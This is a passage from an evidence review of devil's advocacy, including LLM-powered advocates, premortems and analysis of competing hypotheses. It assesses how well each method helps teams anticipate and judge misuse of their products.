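A language model could take over the unpleasant part of playing devil's advocate, because it has no career or friendships to risk. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a prediction from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. The system was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% for Black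 defendants with relatively few earlier offences.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played the advocate in four versions. It challenged either the group's majority opinion or the AI system's prediction, and it either asked a few questions at the start or responded throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the AI system's prediction and responded throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. Challenging the majority, which is what a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no significant effect.

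The positive result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.047, so a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if the advocate had no effect. With four versions to test, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold by luck is about one in five. Participants' impressions did not help in judging the method, since people in the most accurate condition rated their performance and teamwork lowest.

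Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger effect with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three job candidates. A third of the groups talked unaided. In another third the model wrote to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early.

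All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) in each of the other two conditions. The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate messages contributed to the difference, because it did not test the model's three kinds of message separately.

It is also unclear how much more the groups saw. When the model wrote to everyone, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. When it wrote to members privately, the average was 1.9, and the difference from unaided groups could have been chance, yet accuracy improved just as much. Groups helped by the model were also far more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from settling disagreements rather than uncovering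 facts.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the social risk of objecting in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", with instructions that steered the seniors and the junior towards different options. When a language model posted counterarguments of its own, juniors' average rating of the decision process rose from 3.8 to 4.9. But final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across the experiment.

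In another condition, the junior could privately send the model an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors' ratings of how safe they felt fell from 4.3 to 3.2, although this should have been the safest way to disagree, and some were dismayed that their opinions were ignored. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A more capable model might argue better, but that would not sway people who discount an objection because a machine made it. The seniors' reaction is close to Nemeth's account of why people dismiss a human advocate.

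Only one of these recent experiments had an open-ended task. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their own, 15 followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received eight objections generated by a deliberately abrasive model and written from the viewpoint of people such as older residents or city staff. All 45 then revised their proposals.

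| Average per student in the second draft | Reflection alone | Written steps | Model's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Students who faced the model edited their ideas more than students who reflected alone, but they did not add more. The written steps reduced the number of new ideas, apparently because students began rejecting ideas before writing them down. One student said that asking whether people would approve "brought all those ideas down". A team that appoints a critic while it is still collecting misuse scenarios could lose ideas in the same way.

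The model did better on new concerns than on new design ideas. It raised nearly everything the other two groups thought of, along with topics neither group raised. Han and Martelaro compare it to a checklist of common concerns, and one participant found some of its points stereotypical. About half of the labels students gave its objections were "useful" and a quarter were "not useful". These labels are the students' opinions, and the model could not show how common or serious any of the concerns were.

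The students could also tell the model which parts of their plan to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did. Several protected the decision to use AI or a chatbot at all. An insider with the same power over a critic might well put the product's central feature off limits, which would also keep the critic from examining many misuses.

### What carries over to misuse

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed set of options, and in many the researchers knew the best answer. In a hidden profile task, the group's members together hold all the facts they need, whereas a developer looking for misuses may not. Córdova and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their method helps when there is no decisive fact to bring out.

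Information in some companies may nonetheless be spread out as it is in a hidden profile. Support staff read the complaints, engineers know what the next version can do, and the sales team knows who has been asking for it. If each group knows part of a misuse scenario, an advocate who keeps the meeting from ending early might help them combine what they know. At Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the drug discovery company whose scientists had never thought about misuse, nobody had the missing information, and there was no agreed view of misuse for an advocate to attack.

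A devil's advocate is better suited to a case like OpenAI's early cap on the length of GPT-3's output. OpenAI set the cap because it believed long misleading articles were especially dangerous, which would have given an advocate a specific belief to attack. This suggests that teams could use the method to check how they have ranked the misuses they know about, though no experiment has tested it for that purpose.

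The exercise could also leave a team overconfident. Nemeth's participants bolstered their first opinion after hearing an advocate, and some of Han and Martelaro's students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the model. Han and Martelaro warn against substituting artificial criticism for evaluation with the people concerned. If a developer lowers its estimate of the risk after surviving a mock attack, it does so knowing only that one colleague or one model failed to win the argument. Asking team members to write down their estimates before and after the exercise would at least show whether it had only reassured them.

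An advocate from the same team probably shares its blind spots, because telling someone to disagree changes the conclusion they argue for but not what they know. A team with more varied backgrounds may not help either. In her interview with Schlitz, Nemeth gives the example of a president's cabinet, whose members have varied backgrounds but were chosen for loyalty and shared ideology.

That is a reason to invite someone who already disagrees, such as a fraud investigator who thinks the release is a mistake. The Catholic Church did something similar after it abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens's criticism led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

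## Does a premortem uncover new threats or only lower confidence?

In a premortem, the leader asks everyone to assume that the plan has failed and to explain why. A person who names a weakness is then answering the leader's question, not attacking a colleague's work. A devil's advocate, by contrast, objects alone, and colleagues can dismiss the objections because objecting is the advocate's job.

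In Klein's procedure, the team hears a briefing on the plan and then takes four steps:

1. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
3. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a different one until the group has recorded them all.
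4. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air-campaign planners new computer algorithms. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem helped by getting people to say what they already knew, as a devil's advocate also seems to do, rather than by uncovering a threat that nobody in the room had considered.

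### Where the 30% claim comes from

Klein based the premortem on prospective hindsight, imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. He cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

The study by Mitchell and her colleagues does not show that imagining an event has already occurred helps people identify the reasons for it correctly. *The premortem*, by Collins, points out that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The stronger claim has spread anyway. For example, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 review by a group of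 contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, says the method improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

For anyone collecting misuse scenarios, it matters whether the extra reasons are correct, and counting them doesn't show this. Suppose a team would ordinarily list ten reasons for a failure, four of which later prove correct. With 30% more, it lists 13. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the team has still found only four real problems, and the share of its reasons that are correct falls from 40% to 31%. If all three are right, it has found seven, and the share rises to 54%.

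In their 1989 study, Mitchell and her colleagues varied whether they described an event as certain or only possible, and whether they placed it in the past or the future. Certainty mattered more than timing. People wrote longer explanations for events they took to be certain, and drew more on specific episodes. A leader who says "someone will definitely misuse this model next year" might therefore get much the same benefit as one who says it has already happened.

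### The drop in confidence

Researchers have tested the effect on confidence more than any other. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The comparison with cons alone is the most informative because those students were also looking for faults. It suggests that assuming the plan has failed lowers confidence more than ordinary criticism does.

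The students' confidence recovered when they went on to propose solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. That is reasonable if the solutions were good, but a team could also feel more confident simply because it has written something next to each problem.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence with a smaller plan. They asked 53 students to imagine that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between group and individual premortems, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

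Klein invented the premortem and Veinott has worked on it with him, so results from other researchers are useful. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a small pilot. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some then did a premortem, imagining that they had done badly and listing at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

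However, participants who had done a premortem were no more likely than others to use an opportunity to improve their results, for instance by doing some research or revising a prediction. Kaffee and colleagues' survey of language researchers showed a similar gap between concern and action. Klein's full procedure might do better, because its last step makes someone responsible for revising the plan.

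Lower confidence improves calibration only if people were too confident to begin with. Researchers would have to compare the ratings with how the plans turned out to know that, which is impossible with an imaginary password deadline. Lower confidence also doesn't add any misuses to a team's list, though it might lead the team to keep looking.

The length of the list may also affect confidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. A team that struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail might conclude that failure is unlikely. If so, asking for a long list could undo some of the premortem's effect on confidence, even though it should help the team cover more threats.

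### Longer lists

The evidence is mixed on whether premortems help people find more reasons a plan could fail. In 2017, experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise, which also directs attention to what could go wrong. When 72 people each evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team would probably find a wider range by using both than by repeating one.

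EFCOG's larger review covers 39 premortems on real projects over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem, and a typical session took about three hours. EFCOG concluded that the premortem finds risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but the review had no comparison group and did not time another technique on the same projects.

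In the same review, premortems found 313 (74%) of the 425 risks that projects carried through to their formal registers. Later reviews, which went through each project activity by activity, found the other 112. About the same proportion of these were major, so the premortems had missed serious risks as well as minor ones. The 74% also overstates how well the premortem performed, because it came first and got credit for all the obvious risks that any method would have found. However, as EFCOG acknowledges, the later reviewers knew more about the project and had checklists to work from.

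Some practitioners are more enthusiastic. One, writing for the Atlantic Council, recalls that a premortem taught the reviewers something new in every one of about two dozen reviews of US military concepts. But half a day of almost any serious discussion might also have taught them something new.

### Do the reasons prove correct?

One experiment came close to answering this. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) compared premortems with brainstorming. Collins describes a version of the study that Gallop and colleagues published in 2016, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo with a fuse that would detonate it near its target. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some unlikely but potentially catastrophic risks, which the researchers called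 "black swans".

A panel of senior faculty members scored the teams' risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced them. The premortem teams listed more risks that scored highly on both. They were also better at finding the black swans. That measure is much closer to a test of coverage than a count of reasons is, because the reference set came from an actual case that had surprised its planners.

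This is still only one case. Given the team size, the experiment had between 17 and 25 teams, and its reference set contained only a few black swans. The cause of the advantage is also uncertain. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before they talk, while in brainstorming they usually talk from the start. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer distinct ideas than individuals, so writing first could explain part of the advantage, regardless of what people imagine while they write. The experiment also concerned a torpedo upgrade, where no opponent reads the plan and looks for a way around it.

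*Premortem light* (2016) describes a field trial that measured performance instead of lists of possible problems. In small teams, 48 army cadets from a university officer-training programme faced six unfamiliar challenges. Each team did a short premortem before half of the challenges and evaluated its plan in its usual way before the rest. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Every team used both methods, so differences in ability between teams cannot explain the result. The trial doesn't show that the cadets predicted the right problems, since a team that expects trouble may just be quicker to change its approach.

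The cadets' usual routine was a good comparison, because almost any structured discussion may help a team. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses the result it wants, what could help or hinder it, and what to do. Their experiment with 119 three-person teams solving puzzles suggests that the preview improved performance and communication. They designed it as a more optimistic relative of the premortem but compared it only with no preview, so the experiment can't show whether imagining success or failure works better.

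A stricter way to check a list of risks is to compare it with other lists, as hospital researchers have done. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied two related techniques in a service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Staff using the first technique ask "what if?" at each step of a process, while those using the second examine how each step could fail. Two similar groups of five staff used one technique each and identified 61 and 72 risks. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the risks that the service already knew about from investigating incidents, interviewing staff and discussing safety at board meetings.

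Each group missed most of the risks the other found, even though the staff said the workshops were useful and sixty or seventy risks would look thorough to most managers. Neither technique is a premortem, but the same check would work for one. A developer could have two teams hold separate premortems on the same product and compare their lists. If the lists barely overlapped, both teams would have good reason to think that many other scenarios were missing from both.

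### Blaming the user

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi and colleagues, is named for a side effect they call a self-serving bias. People who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort.

The blame may have been fair for some of the tasks, since people at home can't influence a basketball playoff and luck decides many predictions. The health goals and anagrams are better tests because effort and skill matter there. The difference was also clearest in comparison with people who imagined success, who may have given themselves too much credit. The participants were explaining their own individual results, so a team whose members can blame one another or management might behave differently.

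Klein's article contains examples of the same tendency. In a premortem on a billion-dollar environmental project, one executive said it had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a change in a government agency's policies. Both are sensible worries, but neither identifies a flaw in the team's plan.

A team can always blame misuse on the people who committed it, and that explanation is always partly true. Suppose a company imagines that criminals have used its voice-cloning product to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. The team could write "scammers abused our product" or "we let anyone copy a voice without checking that the speaker had agreed". Only the second explanation identifies a decision that the company can change before release. If the bias that Gandhi and colleagues found carries over, premortems on misuse will produce too many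 explanations that blame outsiders. They did not study misuse, so this is a risk to check for, not an established effect.

A case from software design suggests that a team can blame outside causes for a failure and still find something to fix, provided it is then required to look. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, describes two premortems that a team of six held in 2022. They were planning a service that would lend tablets through rural libraries and connect inexperienced computer users with tutors by video. Several of the failures they listed were largely outside their control, such as a loss of phone signal, but they then had to consider how to "design out" each one. For an outage, they proposed a message telling users that the problem was temporary and not their fault. For borrowers who might damage a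 tablet or install harmful software, they proposed locking the device down and tracking it. The study had no comparison group, and the team judged the value of its own exercise.

### "The launch failed" and "someone used this to do harm"

In a standard premortem, the team assumes that the project has failed. Most product teams take failure to mean late delivery, technical faults or a lack of customers, but misuse can occur without any of these. The voice-cloning product might sell very well, partly because scammers are buying it. A team that imagines a failed launch could spend the whole session on prices and server outages without considering who might misuse a successful product.

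Bettin and colleagues' lists fit this worry. Their two premortems produced 30 failures, and the team linked only two of them to borrowers who might act in bad faith. Most of the others were problems such as a dead battery, a lost charger or a long queue for tutors. None of the 30 clearly describes someone using the service to exploit another person, although the service would put strangers in video contact with people who had barely used a computer. The closest is a borrower who leaves a virus on the tablet. This was one small team, and others might respond differently, but its lists show that a team asked an open question about failure can leave out misuse almost entirely.

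Starting from what might break seems to be a different habit of thought from starting with a person who means harm. *Farsight* (2024) classes the two separately in its analysis of how people think up the harms of AI features. An instruction such as "someone used this to do harm" steers people towards imagining such a person, but this could have drawbacks. A team that pictures a single villain may forget about organised groups or customers who begin with legitimate aims. It may also find it easier to put all the blame on the villain.

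None of these premortem experiments compared the two instructions. They varied whether people imagined failure, success or neither, and what other method they used, but not whether the imagined failure involved a person who meant harm. A trial could do so by borrowing the design of the 1989 study and crossing the topic of the question with its certainty:

| | Something that might happen | Something that has happened |
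|---|---|---|
| Failure | "What could make this launch fail?" | "The launch failed. Why?" |
| Misuse | "How could someone use this to do harm?" | "Someone used this to do harm. Who was it, how did they do it, and which of our decisions made it possible?" |

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers would have to include the question about the team's own decisions in all four versions or in none. They would then score each team's scenarios against a list that experts had compiled separately. The teams' own estimates of likelihood would be a poor substitute, because imagining an event can make it seem more probable.

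The most important comparison in the table is with teams that are simply asked about misuse. A similar question was enough to make the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals think about misuse. If teams that imagine a misuse has already happened do no better than teams that are only asked about it, the benefit comes from the topic of the question and the premortem adds little.

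## Does analysis of competing hypotheses improve judgement?

A premortem can give a team a list of ways people might misuse its product. After the release, the team may have to decide whether one of them is happening. Suppose use of an AI writing tool suddenly jumps. The new users could be researchers running a large study, or fraudsters writing to potential victims. Staff may be quick to see fraud in the usage logs if they recently spent an afternoon imagining it, or research if they are proud of the tool.

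Heuer meant analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, which is people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, or to give it more weight than evidence against it. The published experiments give little support to the claim in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the method is "surprisingly effective" and "proven".

### Heuer's procedure

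ACH has eight steps, which Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, set out roughly as follows:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and revise the table.
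5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the smallest total is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine them.

The analyst works across the rows, judging each clue against every hypothesis before moving on to the next. Someone who instead works down the column of a favourite explanation can find apparent support in almost every row, but a clue that fits all the hypotheses equally well has no diagnostic value.

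Ratings usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ones count. ACH therefore ranks a hypothesis with a single −1 and little evidence in its favour above one with four ratings of +2 and one of −2. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but intelligence questions usually concern particular events, which a single fact seldom settles.

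### How counting can mislead

In the invented case of the writing tool, suppose staff at first think researchers and fraudsters are equally likely. They find three clues and estimate how probable each would be under each explanation. If a clue's probability under an explanation is below 0.5, they mark it as inconsistent with that explanation.

| Clue | If the users are researchers | If the users are fraudsters |
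|---|---|---|
| Most of the new accounts are less than a week old | 0.4 (inconsistent) | 0.6 |
| Most requests arrive at night | 0.4 (inconsistent) | 0.6 |
| Most users reply to an email asking about their work | 0.8 | 0.1 (inconsistent) |
| Marks against | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities multiplied together | 0.128 | 0.036 |

The count favours fraud, but the first two clues barely distinguish the explanations. Each is 1.5 times as probable under fraud, so together they favour it by 2.25 to 1. The third clue favours research by 8 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, accounts for the size of these differences. If the clues are independent, the probability that the users are researchers is 0.128 ÷ (0.128 + 0.036), or about 78%. A team that trusted the count might suspend many legitimate accounts.

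Fuller versions of ACH can reduce the problem. An analyst who rates the third clue as highly inconsistent with fraud gives it two marks, which produces a tie. Step 4 might lead the analyst to delete the first two clues, leaving only evidence against fraud. Some versions also weight each rating by the credibility and relevance of the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tests a scheme in which the strongest negative rating counts 4 for a highly credible and relevant clue, while a milder one counts only 1 for a credible clue of low relevance. If staff rated the email replies as highly relevant and the other two clues as barely relevant, fraud would have 4 points against it and research 2, which ranks them correctly.

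These repairs work only if the analyst already senses which clue is important, and Mandel and colleagues found virtually no guidance on how to judge that. They also show that the favoured hypothesis can depend on where an analyst draws the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent". Suppose three analysts agree that five clues count mildly against hypothesis A and that three clues count somewhat more strongly against B. All three analysts score A at −5. One rates all three clues against B as highly inconsistent, scores B at −6, and so favours A. Another rates none of them as highly inconsistent, scores B at −3, and favours B. The third rates two of them as highly inconsistent and scores B at −5, which is a tie.

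The table also leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with. If only one such jump in ten came from researchers, the same three clues would put the probability of research at about 28%, making fraud the more likely explanation, but the count would stay the same.

### A trial with 50 analysts

The most informative test of ACH is a randomised trial by Mandel and colleagues with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a test problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

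The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues about the man, such as the languages he spoke. They also knew what percentage of each tribe fitted each clue, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, later examined the analysts' written working.

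| | With ACH | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Analysts who picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought the clues were and how useful they really were | 0.68 | 0.17 |

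ACH did not improve accuracy. The unaided group did slightly better on the first two measures, but with so few people either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and p = 0.13). A related test found a statistically significant difference in how much of each group's error came from probabilities that added up to too much, at 73% for the ACH group and 50% for the unaided group. The evidence that ACH does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help much. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on average error runs from 2 points better to 11 points worse, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least on this problem.

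The last row of the table shows the best result for ACH in any of these experiments. Analysts who used it were far better at telling which clues mattered. But among those analysts, the people who judged the clues best were no more accurate about the tribes than the others, whereas in the unaided group they were more accurate. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that rating evidence row by row helps people see what is useful, but that they then fail to use what they have learned when they apply the counting rule.

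Most of the analysts did not use ACH properly, so the study may not show how well the method works when followed correctly. Only five of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. But they had just finished their training and had the steps in front of them, so an organisation that adopts ACH would probably see similar mistakes. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instruction.

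Following the rule strictly would not have helped much anyway. If every probability below 0.5 in the trial's figures counts as inconsistent, three tribes tie with five inconsistencies each, and the fourth comes last with seven. The tied tribes include both the most likely, at 46%, and the least likely, at 8%. The last-place tribe should have come second, at 31%, because it makes up almost half the population.

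### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues improved the results much more by adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. The first adjustment made each person's four probabilities add up to 100%. If someone answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, the correction subtracted five points from each. Across both groups, this reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Simply dividing each probability by the total would have reduced it to 13.

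The second adjustment was to average the corrected answers. With all 50 analysts included, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people.

Part of this improvement required no insight from the analysts. Somebody who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is much better than the typical analyst's original answer. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and when the researchers averaged randomly generated probabilities, the error fell by a comparable amount. But unlike larger sets of random numbers, larger groups of analysts also came closer to the correct order of the tribes. The analysts' answers therefore contained some information, which averaging made easier to see.

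An AI developer could copy this in minutes, whereas teaching ACH takes half a day. Three people would separately estimate how likely each explanation of a suspicious pattern is, and someone would rescale each person's estimates to total 100% and then average them. However, the trial used only one problem, with a complete list of explanations and exact figures for every clue. Participants also judged something already true of the captured man, which is a different task from forecasting whether a misuse will happen.

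### Vaguer evidence

Real investigators rarely know that exactly 75% of a group has some attribute, so the tribe problem may have been an unfair test of ACH, which is meant for less precise evidence. Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence, asking 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with one answer labelled "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants whose reliability ranged from complete to unknown. Some participants used the weighted version of ACH and the rest used no set method.

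These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers measured whether people reasoned consistently, which a fixed procedure should at least improve. Participants first said what probability they attached to terms such as "likely" or "fairly reliable". The researchers used these probabilities to calculate what each person should have concluded. ACH made no significant difference to how closely people's answers matched that calculation. Some cases were mirror images of each other, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way. Participants' answers to these were inconsistent by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a gap just short of statistical significance.

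The weights also failed to keep worthless evidence out of the totals. A claim that participants thought was as likely to be false as true should not have favoured either hypothesis, but in their ACH tables it shifted the scores about a third as much as a claim they considered certain.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. After using it, their answers were less coherent and the group average was less accurate. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. Someone reading usage logs could easily make the same mistake by counting new accounts and night-time requests as two clues when both come from a single university course that has just started on the other side of the world.

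### Confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH to reduce a particular bias, so accuracy may be the wrong test of it. The most encouraging result comes from a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues summarised in 2019. Participants received evidence in stages, and the researchers measured how much confidence in an early hypothesis affected how they interpreted later evidence. ACH weakened this effect in people with no experience of analysis but didn't help experienced analysts, partly because they showed less bias to start with.

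That sounds promising for AI developers, whose staff are mostly not trained analysts. But the experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions, and larger experiments with novices have not found a similar benefit. Maegherman and colleagues ran one in 2020 with 191 law students, as described in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024). The students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and then chose what further evidence to collect. Those with ACH training mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, but so did those who had only read about cognitive bias. The two groups also gave similar estimates of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table.

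A short explanation of bias may work as well as ACH, or neither may have been necessary. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because every student received one or the other. In a separate experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel cite, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

Heuer may also have overestimated how common the bias is among professionals. In their 2024 study, Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets tables of evidence with the ratings already filled in. They designed the tables so that each person's choice of hypothesis would show how they had weighed the evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires.

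The participants then saw a table that also showed how credible each piece of evidence was. Among those who had weighed consistent against inconsistent evidence, 98% changed their answer when the credible evidence pointed the other way. Only a third of those who had looked solely at inconsistent evidence did so, although that group had just nine people. The finding is also limited because participants were given ready-made ratings. In practice, an analyst can be biased in choosing which evidence to collect or how to rate it, and this study couldn't detect either bias.

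In the same paper, Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the table on 161 university staff and students. When hypotheses were in columns, as Heuer recommends, 62% chose the answer that someone would reach by looking only at supporting evidence, compared with 39% when hypotheses were in rows. Among those given plain text instead of a table, 67% chose that answer, not much worse than with Heuer's layout. The researchers think rows are easier because people can read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right. A developer who uses such a table loses nothing by putting hypotheses in rows, but the result rests on a single task with two hypotheses.

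### Reviews that disagree

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 structured techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A review published in 2023 examined the same three and found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for ACH. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which Mandel wrote with John Wilcox, covered six experiments. It concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful. It advised intelligence agencies not to make the method compulsory.

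Some of the disagreement arises because most of the larger experiments appeared after Coulthart's review. The earlier experiments had mixed results. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published one of the first in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found significant advantages over less formal approaches. According to Artner and colleagues, a study from the same military college in the same year found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other.

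Coulthart judged ACH favourably, but also found that weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, which counts against Heuer's rule. A small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result, and both findings are consistent with the results from the Dutch analysts. Together they suggest that any benefit of ACH comes from comparing explanations carefully, and that counting only the evidence against them adds little.

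The critical evidence also has a weakness, because much of it comes from one circle of researchers. Mandel worked on the 50-analyst trial, both experiments with Karvetski and the 2024 review. The experiments by Whitesmith and by Maegherman and colleagues strengthen the conclusion, since other researchers using different tasks also found no advantage.

In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues found that intelligence reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but the study provides almost no evidence about ACH. They examined 63 reports and found signs of a structured technique in 18, none of which they described as using ACH. More than half of the 18 used alternative scenarios, a technique for imagining several futures. That technique naturally broadens the range of outcomes a report covers, while ACH, a method for choosing between explanations, need not do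 so. Analysts may have used ACH in their early work without mentioning it, though Artner and colleagues thought hidden use of structured techniques was unlikely in most of the CIA papers.

### Visible reasoning and wider hypotheses

Supporters of ACH have never defended it on accuracy alone. Heuer recommended it for controversial issues, where analysts may want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. He also thought a table helps colleagues find exactly where they disagree and makes the argument less personal. In a dispute over the writing tool, one person might discover that a colleague suspects fraud only because of the new accounts. They could then argue about that clue instead of each other's attitude to risk.

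The 50-analyst trial gives this some support. Twenty-three of the analysts who used ACH listed all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 17 of the unaided analysts. Fifteen ACH users checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one unaided analyst. A reviewer would find the ACH users' working easier to inspect.

But nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. All 16 of the unaided analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow reached a conclusion that matched their reasoning. An ACH table is of limited use as an audit trail if the analyst decided on some other basis, and it could mislead a reviewer who assumes the conclusion came from the table.

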